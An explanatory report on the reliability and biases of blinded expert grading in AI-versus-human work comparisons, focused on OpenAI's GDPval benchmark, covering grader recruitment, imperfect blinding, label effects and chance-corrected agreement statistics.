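# Reliability and Biases of Blinded Expert Comparisons of AI and Human Work

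## How experts grade AI and human work without knowing which is which

A blinded expert comparison tests AI systems on professional work. An AI system and a working professional each complete the same assignment, such as a market report or a budget spreadsheet. Another professional from the same occupation then judges which result is better, without knowing which came from the AI. Researchers repeat this across many assignments and publish the share that the AI won. AI companies cite that share as evidence of how their systems compare with human experts.

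A *deliverable* is the finished work product, and the *grader* is the person who judges it. The professional's deliverable is the *human baseline*. In a *pairwise comparison*, the grader chooses the better of two deliverables for the same assignment, though some tests also allow a tie. *Blinding* means hiding from the grader which deliverable came from a person and which from an AI.

GDPval is a prominent test of this kind, which OpenAI announced in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025). It is named after gross domestic product because its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and its headline results come from human grading of those 220. The fullest account of the grading is in *GDPVAL*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, the version of the paper for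 the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. Unlike the 2025 preprint, it has an appendix on how OpenAI found and paid its experts.

### Why people do the judging

Many AI tests, such as multiple-choice chemistry exams and some programming exercises, can be graded with an answer key or automatic checks, but most professional deliverables have neither.

*GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025), a blog post on the benchmark, reproduces in full an auditing task from the public set. The auditor starts with a spreadsheet of a bank's anti-financial-crime metrics, in which each row has values for two quarters. The auditor must work out a sample size for 90% confidence and a 10% tolerable error rate, calculate the change between quarters for each row, and choose which rows to test. Together, the chosen rows must cover large swings, five entities with past issues, two high-risk metrics, rows with zeros in both quarters,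 certain countries, and every division.

Part of this audit sampling task has a right answer. If an entity had 23 clients in the second quarter and 22 in the third, the change is −4.3%. The right sample size is less clear. One standard auditing approach assumes the sample will contain no errors and looks for the smallest $n$ with $0.9^n \leq 0.1$, which is 22 rows. The general formula for estimating a proportion gives $1.645^2 \times 0.25 / 0.1^2$, or 68 rows, before any correction for the size of the population. An auditor could defend either number, and with either one, many different selections of rows would satisfy the criteria. A short script could check the arithmetic and the coverage, but not whether a senior auditor would sign off on the sample.

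Patwardhan and colleagues note that, besides correctness, graders often weigh structure, style, format, aesthetics and relevance. Even the scoring checklist for the auditing task gives 5 points for "Overall formatting and style", against 2 for giving the workbook the right name and file type. Part of that checklist appears in the *GDPval* documentation of EvalScope, a toolkit for running AI evaluations. One workbook may have a sound sample but messy, unlabeled columns, while another is neatly formatted but leaves out Pakistan. Someone who does the job is the obvious person to decide which matters more, so OpenAI made head-to-head comparison by human experts its main measure. It also trained an AI model to imitate the graders, but described the model as not yet reliable enough to replace them.

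### One task from request to verdict

The conference poster *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write a standard operating procedure, as a PDF, for entering "hale club" reservations. The hale club is a secondary membership that lets incoming members stay on the property before or while they buy or build a home there. The request comes with two Word files, one listing the steps and the other containing screenshots of the booking software. The PDF should be easy to follow, carry professional branding and work both in print and on a screen, because the whole concierge team will use it as their official reference.

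An expert in the occupation writes a request based on real work experience and produces a deliverable for it. Reviewers then go over each task at least three times, and five times on average. Among other things, they check that another member of the occupation could complete it with the files provided. The AI model gets the same request and files and produces its own deliverable in one attempt. It cannot ask questions or send a draft for comment.

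According to OpenAI, graders compare the AI's work with deliverables "produced by task writers". The human work therefore comes from the professional who wrote the request and already knew what a good answer would look like, rather than from someone seeing the request for the first time. That probably helps the human side a little, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

Next, the grader opens the request, the two Word files and the two unlabeled PDFs. A careful grader would check that every step on the list appears in both procedures, in the right order. The grader would also check whether the screenshots are next to the steps they illustrate, and whether a new colleague could book a stay using the document. Then the grader ranks the PDFs and writes down why. For the statistics, each verdict counts as 1 if the grader preferred the AI's deliverable, 0 if the grader preferred the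 human's, and 0.5 for a tie.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, describes the procedure as a comparison of two documents. *GDPval*, a preprint by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), describes graders ranking "two or more" unlabeled deliverables. Some graders may therefore have ranked several AI versions alongside the human one. In that case, each AI version's rank above or below the human deliverable would count as a separate pairwise comparison.

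Judges' written reasons show what they consider when they reach a verdict. In *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), OpenAI quoted a GDPval judge who admired one AI output for its "surprisingly well designed layout and advice" and added that one of the two deliverables still had "some minor errors to correct". The judge had to decide how much layout, substance and mistakes should each count towards a single verdict, and another judge might have given the errors more weight.

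OpenAI also used these reasons to study why models lose. Patwardhan and colleagues read through them, found that most concerned instruction following, factual accuracy or formatting, and had a model sort them into finer types. For GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, graders cited missing content in 5.4% of all samples, broken formatting in 5.05% and factual errors in 2.22%. Patwardhan and colleagues conclude that factual errors are relatively rare. But the sorting relied only on the graders' comments, so the count would leave out any factual errors the graders missed, and those are easier to miss than broken formatting.

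### Nine verdicts per task

For the published results, OpenAI ran each of seven models three times on every task, because the same model can produce a good PDF on one attempt and a poor one on the next. Three graders judged each output, which makes nine comparisons per task for each model, 45 per occupation and 1,980 across the public set. Patwardhan and colleagues report that a comparison took over an hour on average, so testing one model took close to 2,000 hours of professional time, about what a full-time employee works in a year.

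The repetition helps average out variation in the model's output and in the graders' tastes. Still, nine verdicts on one task are less informative than nine verdicts on nine different tasks, because the verdicts on one task all share the same request and human deliverable. If the concierge who wrote the baseline did unusually poor work, the AI gains in all nine comparisons, and adding graders won't correct for it.

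### Who the graders were and how long they took

OpenAI recruited experts through ads on LinkedIn and similar platforms and by approaching people directly. Applicants needed fluent English and at least four years of full-time experience in their occupation. OpenAI screened them using their résumés and an AI-assisted interview, and prospective graders also filled in a questionnaire about their occupation. About 10% of applicants passed. Most of the experts lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. OpenAI collected no demographic information beyond region and work history. None of the paper's authors did any grading.

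Patwardhan and colleagues report GDPval's often-cited average of 14 years' experience for the professionals who created the tasks. For graders, the safe figure to cite is the four-year minimum.

OpenAI paid experts at least $40 an hour, with higher rates based on occupation and experience, regardless of whether the AI or human work won. It also paid for training time. The live training calls on grading standards and common errors were for experts who wrote tasks. Contributors could use office hours and a chat channel during both writing and grading. Staff monitored how long people took, and reviewers flagged work that looked careless. Experts chose how much to do in one session, and OpenAI did not randomize the items.

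Graders could also occasionally earn bonuses for completing more work, subject to quality checks. Such bonuses are common in large contract projects, but they gave some graders a reason to work faster. Graders who hurry are most likely to skimp on slow checks, such as recalculating a column that already looks fine.

On average, a grader spent 109 minutes grading a given task for the first time, while a professional took 404 minutes to do it. At median wages, the grading cost $86 and the work cost $361. OpenAI's software recorded the grading time, while the task writers estimated the working time and other experts in the occupation checked their estimates. The paper also gives a different working time in a summary table for the same 220 tasks, with a mean of 9.49 hours and a median of 5. Depending on the mean used, graders spent between a fifth and slightly over a quarter of the time the job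 takes.

Those 109 minutes are far more than a quick thumbs up or down would take, but too few to redo the work on a typical task. In that time, the grader also has to read the request, the reference files and at least two deliverables. So graders must be relying on reading and spot checks for much of what they conclude.

### What can go wrong with a verdict

Suppose an AI and a human auditor each complete ten tasks like the one above, and three graders compare the two workbooks for each task. Someone then recalculates every cell to establish which workbook in each pair was actually better.

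| Comparison | Really better | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| 4 | AI | Human | AI | AI |
| 5 | Human | AI | AI | AI |
| 6–7 | Human | Human | AI | AI |
| 8–10 | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| AI win rate | 40% | 40% | 70% | 70% |

The *win rate* is the share of comparisons in which the grader judges the AI deliverable better. It is easy to confuse with the *win-or-tie rate*, which also counts comparisons the grader calls equal. For instance, Arora reports a 47.6% win rate for the model Claude Opus 4.1, but in the paper that number includes ties. *Parity* is the point at which graders prefer AI and human deliverables equally often, which would be five wins each in this example. The AI in the table is below parity, though someone who saw only grader B's judgments would think it was well above.

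Grader A made two mistakes, one in each direction. These are *random grading errors*, which are as likely to help one side as the other. Here they happened to cancel out, leaving the win rate at 40%. But random errors can shift the total when one side is better most of the time, because that side has more wins to lose.

Grader B made three mistakes, all in favor of the AI. That is *bias*, a tendency to err in one direction. It could realistically happen with this task. In the spreadsheet that Arora shows, column H contains the third quarter and column I the second, but the instructions reverse them, referring to "Q2 and Q3 data (columns H and I)". Someone who follows the instructions without looking at the headers will calculate every change backwards, so a fall from 23 clients to 22 becomes a rise. If the AI did this in comparisons 5 to 7 but produced the tidier workbook, a grader who didn't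 recalculate the column would see plausible percentages in a nice layout and might prefer the AI's work.

Grader C made the same choices as B, so the two agree on all ten comparisons and are wrong about the same three. A hundred more graders with their habits would still report 70%, and the result would look very precise. Grader A, the most accurate of the three, agrees with the others on only seven comparisons and so looks like the outlier.

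A verdict is *reliable* to the extent that another grader, or the same grader on another day, would reach it too. It is *valid* to the extent that it tracks the quality it is supposed to measure. Disagreement tells us something about validity, because if one workbook really is better and two graders pick different winners, one of them has made a mistake. Agreement doesn't show that the graders are right, since both could have made the same mistake.

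How good a concierge manual looks depends almost entirely on what experienced professionals prefer, but whether a percentage change is positive or negative doesn't depend on their preferences at all. Most deliverables in GDPval mix both kinds of quality. The more a task depends on correct figures, as a spreadsheet does, the more room there is for a whole panel of experts to be wrong together.

Readers of any published win rate can ask whether another expert would agree with it and whether that expert would be right. GDPval has direct evidence on the first question. Its graders agreed with each other 71% of the time on OpenAI's measure. In a follow-up, Patwardhan and colleagues showed other experts a set of GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the human's work, and in about 23% of the ratings, the new expert judged the AI's work better. These experts apparently knew which work was the AI's,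 because the answer options referred to "the model completion". The follow-up also covered only GPT-5's losses. Without the same check on its wins, there is no way to tell whether the original graders favored either side.

The paper provides much less evidence on whether the experts were right. OpenAI did not report testing its graders on deliverables with mistakes it already knew about.

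## What blinding hides and what graders can still infer

An expert comparing two unlabeled deliverables may still recognize the AI's from its phrasing, layout or mistakes. *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia* hid the names of three chatbots from medical reviewers, but called this "model-name blinding rather than complete style blinding". The study also gave each chatbot the same code letter on all 40 questions, so a reviewer who worked out which chatbot was B would have known it from then on.

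GDPval's blinding is limited in much the same way. OpenAI removed model names from the filenames, but Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts may still have been able to infer a deliverable's source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. OpenAI did not edit the style or content, "to preserve sample identity", presumably because an edited deliverable would no longer be the model's own work.

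Graders could recognize AI work by its formatting as well as its prose. More than half of the PDFs GPT-5 generated contained stray black squares, which a grader could learn to associate with AI after seeing them once or twice. OpenAI also told everyone involved what the project was for. A grader who knows that one deliverable is a person's and the other an AI's only has to recognize one to identify both.

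The win rate partly measures what professionals think of AI if graders guess which deliverable is the AI's, have opinions about AI, and let those opinions affect their verdicts. Researchers have tested each of these steps, but rarely together or on deliverables as long as GDPval's.

### How well readers recognize AI work

In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries of simulated primary care electronic health* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025), seven primary care doctors rated short summaries of invented patient records. GPT-4 had written half, and the doctors' colleagues had written the other half. In *Confidence without consensus* (Hack, Resnik and colleagues, 2026), eight urologists received 60 research abstracts, 45 of them written by three 2026 AI models. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska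 and Iyyer, 2025), hired freelancers sorted nonfiction articles into human and AI writing.

| Readers | AI work recognized as AI | Human work recognized as human |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors (Shemtob and colleagues) | 88.1% | 91.4% |
| Urologists (Hack and colleagues) | 49.3% | 62.4% |
| Frequent users of AI for writing (Russell and colleagues) | 92.7% | about 96% |
| Other freelancers (Russell and colleagues) | 56.7% | about 48% |

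Experience with AI writing explains part of the spread. By majority vote, the five frequent AI users in Russell's study misjudged only one of 300 articles. The other freelancers did no better than chance but were still confident in their answers. But skill at detecting one model's writing doesn't always carry over to the next model. One of the five caught at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three rounds, then only 17% when the articles came from o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model.

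How researchers present the work probably also affects how well graders can identify its source. Shemtob's doctors could compare both summaries of each record. The urologists read abstracts one at a time, with the four versions of each study spread through the sequence. They recognized 56.8% of the abstracts by GPT-5.5 and 40.0% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6. They didn't agree with each other about which abstracts were AI-written, and their confidence didn't predict their accuracy.

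AI writing from 2026 is still recognizable, though. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reports that leading AI models can identify AI prose about as well as software trained for the purpose, so the prose contains detectable traces even when a urologist misses them.

GDPval's setup is closer to that of the doctors, because graders saw the competing deliverables together and spent over an hour on them. They probably recognized the 2025 models' output much better than chance, especially if they used AI in their own work. But we can't infer a recognition rate for spreadsheets and slide decks from studies of short texts.

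### What happens when raters are told the source

The cleanest test of whether graders' beliefs about the source change their verdicts is to keep the work the same and change the label. The best recent test of this kind with professionals is *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), in which 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code. Each piece carried a randomly assigned note on whether its author had used AI and whether the author was junior or senior. The AI note lowered ratings of the author's competence by a negligible 0.07 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, and didn't measurably change ratings of the code.

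Engineers did rate identical code as lower quality, less readable and less secure when it was attributed to a junior colleague, so information about the author can sway experts too. But these engineers didn't seem to penalize AI use, perhaps because 97.8% of them used AI to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment by Gai and colleagues at a Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. That penalty almost vanished among reviewers who had adopted AI themselves.

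There are two reasons not to apply the Microsoft result directly to GDPval. Butler and colleagues didn't check whether every engineer had noticed the AI note, and anyone who missed it would have diluted the effect. The note also described a person using AI as a tool, whereas in GDPval the AI does the whole job. That difference can matter, at least to AI models reviewing research papers. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), they didn't significantly penalize papers with disclosed AI assistance but did mark down those with a disclosed AI author.

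For work that an AI did alone, the clearest evidence of label effects comes from people who weren't experts. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) showed 556 people pairs of passages retelling the same story in a set style, one by the French writer Raymond Queneau, in English translation, and the other by GPT-4. Asked which better matched the style, people chose the AI's passage 55.3% of the time without labels and 47.8% with correct labels. When the labels were swapped, so that the AI's passage appeared to be Queneau's, they chose it 61.5% of the time, 13.7 percentage points more than with correct labels. Lay raters in *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) also slightly preferred AI texts when the texts were unlabeled, but strongly preferred whichever text was labeled as human.

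In Haverals and Martin's study, a famous author's name may have added to the effect among readers. The researchers tested more neutral labels only on AI judges, which reacted to the original labels even more strongly than people did.

GDPval graders know they are looking at a mix of human and AI work, which may also affect their judgments. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with identical, human-written Airbnb profiles. Telling participants that an AI had written a profile lowered their trust in it only when they believed the set contained both human and AI profiles.

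### Why the direction of the bias isn't obvious

Imperfect blinding could make AI win rates too low or too high. Most of the label effects go against AI, and if GDPval's graders also disliked AI work and usually recognized it, the AI win rates would be too low. But OpenAI has published nothing on the graders' attitudes, and people who answer an advertisement to help evaluate AI may like it more than their colleagues do. If so, recognizing the AI's deliverable could help it win.

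Attitudes also vary between professions. *Information leaflets vs artificial intelligence* compared ChatGPT's answers to stroke survivors' questions with text from charities. Clinicians preferred the AI's answer 34% of the time, while researchers preferred it 54% of the time. Some of that gap may exist because the groups want different things from a leaflet. Still, in a benchmark that covers 44 occupations, graders could easily be biased against AI in one occupation and towards it in another, and the average would not show either bias.

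In an essay contest run by the journal *Stroke*, reviewers guessed authorship correctly exactly half the time, according to Hack and colleagues. They gave the AI essays higher marks for composition but were strongly biased against essays they suspected of being AI-written. Because they guessed so poorly, they would have suspected human authors about as often as the AI.

A bias against recognizable AI work could also distort the ranking of models. The urologists took GPT-5.5's abstracts for human writing 43.2% of the time and Claude's 60.0% of the time, nearly as often as the real human abstracts. Graders who dislike AI would therefore penalize GPT-5.5 more often, even if the two models' work were equally good.

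### Asking graders to guess

Clinical trials have a similar problem. A patient who works out that the pill is a placebo may report less improvement, and a doctor who works it out may record less. Some trials therefore ask patients, and sometimes their assessors, which treatment they think the patient received. Most trials never check whether blinding worked, according to *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*.

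Researchers often summarize the answers with Bang's blinding index, which they calculate separately for each group:

$$B = \frac{\text{correct guesses} - \text{incorrect guesses}}{\text{all answers, including "don't know"}}$$

An index of 1 means everyone guessed correctly, 0 is what random guessing would give, and −1 means everyone was wrong. *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain's extended triple-network following* applies a common rule of thumb that counts blinding as successful at 0.30 or below. An older measure, James's index, gives one number for the whole trial and treats "don't know" as a sign of successful blinding. *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes of Imperfectly Blinded Controlled Clinical* explains that Bang and colleagues objected that some people say they don't know merely out of caution.

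Both groups' guesses are needed to judge whether people could tell the treatments apart. *Effect of percutaneous electrical stimulation with high-frequency alternating currents at 30 kHz* reports a blinding index for participants of 0.46 with real stimulation and −0.44 with sham stimulation. Most people in both groups thought they were getting real stimulation, so they weren't really telling the two apart. The assessor often could, with an index of 0.48 for the real group and 0.46 for the sham group.

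In a pairwise comparison, it is enough to ask graders which deliverable came from the AI. Suppose they answer for 100 pairs and get 60 right and 20 wrong, with 20 "don't know". The index is (60 − 20)/100 = 0.40, so by the rule of thumb the blinding failed.

But that number doesn't prove that graders recognized anything. Graders who can't spot AI style at all might simply assume that the worse deliverable is the AI's. If the AI is worse in 70 of the 100 pairs, they will guess right 70 times and wrong 30 times, and the index is again 0.40. Their verdicts came before their guesses, so the guesses couldn't have biased them. Asking for the guess before the verdict avoids this problem, but it encourages graders to think about the source while they judge. It may be better to ask afterwards and have graders give a reason, as *Dual‐Wavelength Laser Therapy for Painful Diabetic Peripheral Neuropathy*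 did with patients. The reasons can help separate guesses based on recognition ("it called itself Grok") from guesses based on quality ("it was sloppier").

Some comparisons of AI and expert work have asked graders to guess which work came from the AI. From the counts that Shemtob and colleagues published, the blinding index is 0.87 for the doctors' summaries and 0.80 for the AI's, so the blinding hardly worked. For Hack's urologists, it is about 0.24 for human abstracts and −0.01 for AI ones. GDPval reports no guesses. Neither does *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2026), although its AI beat human audiologists in all 58 simulated consultations and the AI's style could well have been recognizable.

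As a rough estimate, suppose that correctly identifying the AI's deliverable lowers its chance of winning by $d$ percentage points, and that mistaking it for the human's raises its chance by the same amount. The win rate then shifts by $-B \times d$. Haverals and Martin's results suggest a $d$ of about 7, half of the 13.7-point gap. If $B$ is 0.8, an AI that would otherwise win half of comparisons would win about 44%. With graders like the Microsoft engineers, $d$ would be close to zero, so recognition would hardly matter. Graders' own guesses may also affect them less than a printed label would.

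The doctors' ratings show how hard it is to separate bias from fair judgment. On average, they gave their colleagues' summaries 7.39 out of 10 and the AI's 7.00. Shemtob and colleagues warn that recognizing who wrote a summary may have biased the doctors toward their own colleagues. But the doctors also agreed that a summary was free of superfluous information in 91.9% of ratings for their colleagues' work and only 40.5% for the AI's. The superfluous information could have revealed which summaries were the AI's, and it could also have been a fair reason to rate them lower.

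### Rewriting both deliverables in one style

Shemtob and colleagues suggest that future studies reformat the texts so that raters can't tell them apart by style. A light version of this is fairly easy for plain text. In *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology*, researchers put answers from five AI models into the same font and layout, and none of the three cancer specialists reported recognizing a model. This was an easier test of blinding than GDPval's, since all the answers came from AI and the specialists knew it.

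A more thorough version would have an AI model rewrite both deliverables in the same voice, but that may still not hide the source. By majority vote, the five frequent users in Russell's study identified every AI article that the researchers had paraphrased and every o1-pro article that the researchers had tried to make sound human. Content can also reveal the source. GPT-5.5's urology abstracts contained about twice as many numbers as those from any other source, and a faithful rewrite would keep them.

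The bigger problem is that style is part of the work. The golf club in Hawaii asked for an easy-to-follow manual with professional branding, and a concierge who produced one deserves credit for it. A rewrite could also fix a defect that the client would have had to deal with, or introduce a wrong number. When OpenAI told GPT-5 to check its formatting, the black squares disappeared and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Some of that gain could have come from the AI being harder to recognize, but removing the squares also improved the work.

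For an audit sample, it would make sense to copy both sets of rows and calculations into one plain template, have graders judge the substance there, and have them judge the original files separately. This would help much less with a branded manual or a slide deck. Researchers could instead keep the original formatting and measure how graders react to the source by labeling some pairs correctly and swapping the labels on others, as Haverals and Martin did. This would mislead some graders, and they would believe the swapped labels only if researchers had first removed the places where Grok names itself.

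## How far graders agree, and how agreement is measured

Two experts who don't know which deliverable came from an AI can still disagree about which is better. *Agreement* is how closely their verdicts on the same pair match. Researchers use several measures of agreement, and the same set of verdicts can look excellent on one and poor on another.

### GDPval's 70.8%

GDPval starts from the scores it uses for win rates, so a verdict $H$ is 1 for the AI, 0 for the human and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is

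$$A = 1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

Agreement between two graders is 1 if they prefer the same deliverable, 0.5 if one picks a winner and the other calls it a tie, and 0 if they pick different winners. When three graders judge the same comparison, Patwardhan and colleagues average the scores of the three possible pairs. If two graders prefer the AI's work and one prefers the human's, one pair scores 1 and two score 0, so agreement is one third. If one grader prefers the AI's work, one calls it a tie and one prefers the human's, agreement is also one third, because two pairs score 0.5 and the other scores 0.

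Agreement between GDPval's graders averaged 70.8% across deliverables. This excludes 12 of the 220 public tasks, which OpenAI's automated grader couldn't handle reliably. If there had been no ties, agreement among three graders on any deliverable could only have been 100%, if they were unanimous, or one third, if they split two to one. An average of 70.8% would then mean that they were unanimous on about 56% of deliverables and split on the other 44%.

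### What graders would score by guessing

The realistic floor for this measure is above zero. A tie is never more than half a point from another grader's answer, so a grader who answers "tie" every time without opening a file still scores at least 50%.

Graders who guess can agree more often than that when one side usually wins. Suppose two graders ignore the work and each pick the AI at random with probability $p$. They both pick the AI with probability $p^2$ and both pick the human with probability $(1-p)^2$, so their expected agreement is the sum. The table gives this sum for five of the models OpenAI tested, treating every verdict as a win or a loss.

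| Model | Published win rate | Agreement expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 78% |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 59% |
| o3 | 35.2% | 54% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (with ties) | 47.6% | 50% |

*Chance-corrected agreement* is the graders' agreement above what guessing would produce, divided by the most it could be. For win rates like those of the two strongest models, guessing would produce about 51% agreement. The graders agreed 70.8% of the time, so the corrected figure is (0.708 − 0.51)/(1 − 0.51), or about 0.4.

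The corrected figure may still be too high, because the 70.8% seems to be an average over models of very different strength. The chance levels in the table average 59%, which would lower the corrected figure to about 0.3. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the individual verdicts.

Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was highest for the weaker models. They explain that graders can more easily tell these models' outputs from human work and are less likely to prefer them. Part of this pattern is due to chance agreement. With GPT-4o, a person who always chose the human deliverable would agree with a real grader about 87% of the time, so high agreement on a weak model doesn't show that graders judged its work more accurately.

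The win rate also helps to explain OpenAI's follow-up on GPT-5's losses, in which 23% of the new ratings favored the AI. The paper describes this as roughly in line with the graders' usual level of agreement, which is 70.8% and implies 29% disagreement. The rate is lower among losses because GPT-5 loses more often than it wins. Out of 100 comparisons, it wins about 39 and loses 61. If a second grader disagrees on 29, about half of those disagreements turn losses into wins, which is 24% of the losses (14.6 out of 61). The other half turn wins into losses, so if GPT-5's agreement was about average, a new grader would have overturned about 37% of its wins (14.6 out of 39), which OpenAI didn't recheck.

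### Do the standard statistics fit GDPval?

The correction above has the same form as Cohen's kappa, the best-known agreement statistic for two graders:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if the graders answered independently at their usual rates. In the earlier example of ten audit workbooks, graders A and B agreed on seven. A chose the AI four times and B seven times, so $P_e$ is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46, and kappa is 0.44. Graders B and C, who made the same three mistakes, have a perfect kappa of 1.

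Patwardhan and colleagues don't report kappa. They write that kappa and similar statistics are "less directly applicable here" because GDPval's verdicts are ordinal, with a tie ranked between a loss and a win. That is a fair objection to basic kappa, which treats a disagreement between a win and a tie as equal to one between a win and a loss.

*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing agreement statistics, describes a weighted kappa from 1968 that gives partial credit for near matches. With linear weights, the credit shrinks in proportion to the distance between the two verdicts. On a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1, a match earns full credit, verdicts one step apart earn half and opposite verdicts earn none. These values equal $1 - |H_1 - H_2|$, so GDPval's measure is the observed agreement used in a linearly weighted kappa, without the correction for chance.

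A more practical difficulty is that Cohen's kappa assumes the same two graders judge everything, whereas GDPval drew on a pool of graders in each occupation. Krippendorff's alpha avoids this. It allows any number of graders, ordinal answers and missing ratings, and it works with disagreement rather than agreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average distance between verdicts on the same deliverable, and $D_e$ is the average distance expected by chance. For GDPval, $D_o$ is 0.292 and $D_e$ is about 0.49, so alpha is again 0.4. OpenAI could have calculated alpha from data it already had.

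### When almost everyone gives the same answer

Chance correction has a well-known problem when one answer dominates. The clearest recent example comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), in which 45 scientists judged individual criticisms from peer reviews of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. People wrote some of the reviews and AI models wrote the others. For 908 of the criticisms, two scientists independently decided whether the criticism was correct. Scientists who thought it was correct then rated its significance and, unless they considered it insignificant, the evidence offered for it.

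| Question | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this human-written criticism correct? | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Is this AI-written criticism correct? | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| How significant is the criticism? | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Does it have enough evidence? | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The kappa of 0.12 in the top row is "slight" agreement under a common set of labels, and the AC1 of 0.81 is "almost perfect", although both measure agreement on the same 568 pairs of judgments. James notes that not all researchers accept the cutoffs for these labels.

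Kappa and Gwet's AC1 estimate chance agreement differently. A kappa of 0.12 with 84.7% raw agreement implies chance agreement of about 83%, as would result if each scientist accepted roughly 90% of the criticisms. For a yes-or-no question, AC1 estimates chance agreement as $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the overall share of "yes" answers. This estimate falls as the answers become more lopsided. At 90% acceptance it is 18%, so most of the observed agreement counts as agreement beyond chance.

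Kim and colleagues treat AC1 as their main measure and attribute the low kappa to the "kappa paradox", the tendency of kappa to fall when one answer is very common. But the low kappa also reflects an important disagreement, because the two scientists mostly disagreed about which criticisms were wrong. They agreed often overall because both accepted most criticisms. The published figures imply that, out of every 100 human-written criticisms, both scientists accepted about 83, both rejected 2, and they split on 15. When one scientist rejected a criticism, the other also rejected it only about one time in five.

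For AI-written criticisms, the same calculation gives about 80 that both scientists accepted, 7 that both rejected and 12 on which they split. When one scientist rejected a criticism, the other also rejected it more than half the time. The acceptance rates, about 90% and 86%, are too similar to explain why kappa is four times as high for AI criticisms. The scientists did agree more about which AI criticisms were wrong, but neither raw agreement nor AC1 shows much of the difference.

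The best statistic depends on its use. A journal editor can use the 85% agreement rate to estimate how often a second scientist would give the same answer. If the editor wants scientists to filter out bad criticisms, kappa is more useful, and the three counts behind it are better still.

### Accepting work and comparing it

The same problem affects the 94.4% agreement rate reported in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tested AI agents on freelance projects such as architectural drawings, games and videos. Evaluators compared each AI deliverable with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's. Mazeika and colleagues call their agreement rate high reliability.

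But the best agent passed only 2.5% of projects. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of the work would agree 94% of the time by chance. The agreement rate can't be corrected exactly for chance, because the published pass rates come from majority votes of three evaluators and don't show how often each evaluator accepted work. Still, the 94.4% is good evidence only that most of the work was unacceptable, and it is little help in judging whether evaluators agreed on the few deliverables that might have passed.

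The evaluators also compared pairs of AI deliverables, with ties allowed. They gave the same answer 56.9% of the time and chose opposite winners 5.9% of the time. In the remaining 37.2%, one chose a winner and the other called a tie. GDPval's scale gives half credit for those cases, which makes the agreement 75.5%, slightly above GDPval's 70.8%. The published figure of 56.9% isn't directly comparable with GDPval's because it gives those cases no credit.

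Mazeika and colleagues compare the 56.9% with a chance level of 33%, which is correct only if evaluators use the three answers equally often. They also conclude from the 5.9% that evaluators nearly always agree on which work is better, but this depends on how common ties were, because evaluators who call many pairs equal will rarely contradict each other.

### How the gap in quality affects agreement

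Some studies have graders score each piece of work separately instead of choosing between two. The usual statistic for such scores is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than from the graders. It depends heavily on how much the items differ in quality. Suppose graders' scores scatter around an item's true quality with a standard deviation of half a point. If true quality has a standard deviation of one point across items, the intraclass correlation is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. If that standard deviation is only a quarter of a point, the correlation falls to 0.2 with the same graders.

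*Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI wrote better plans for lung cancer research when it had access to a package of research instructions and tools. Two blinded experts rated 21 outputs on a seven-point scale. The plans made with the package averaged 5.50 and the others 5.11, a difference of 0.39. The two experts' scores for the same plan typically differed by more than that, at 0.67 points.

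The intraclass correlation for a single expert was −0.15, so the experts' scores for these plans gave almost no information about which were better. The correlation estimates a share of variation, which can't be negative, but the estimate can fall below zero when a sample is small and the items differ less than the graders do.

A study can detect an effect smaller than the disagreement between graders if it averages over enough items. With 21 plans, the 95% confidence interval for the difference still included zero, running from −0.04 to 0.90. Four times as many plans would make the interval about half as wide.

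Audiologists rating AI and human consultations also agreed only moderately, but the gap between the AI and human scores was much larger. Li and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.57 for a single rater. The AI led by an average of 1.35 points on a five-point scale, and when the same rater scored both consultations for a case, the AI's scored higher in 107 of 115 pairs. Individual raters' average gaps ranged from 0.64 to 2.34 points, so they disagreed about how much better the AI was but nearly always agreed that it was better.

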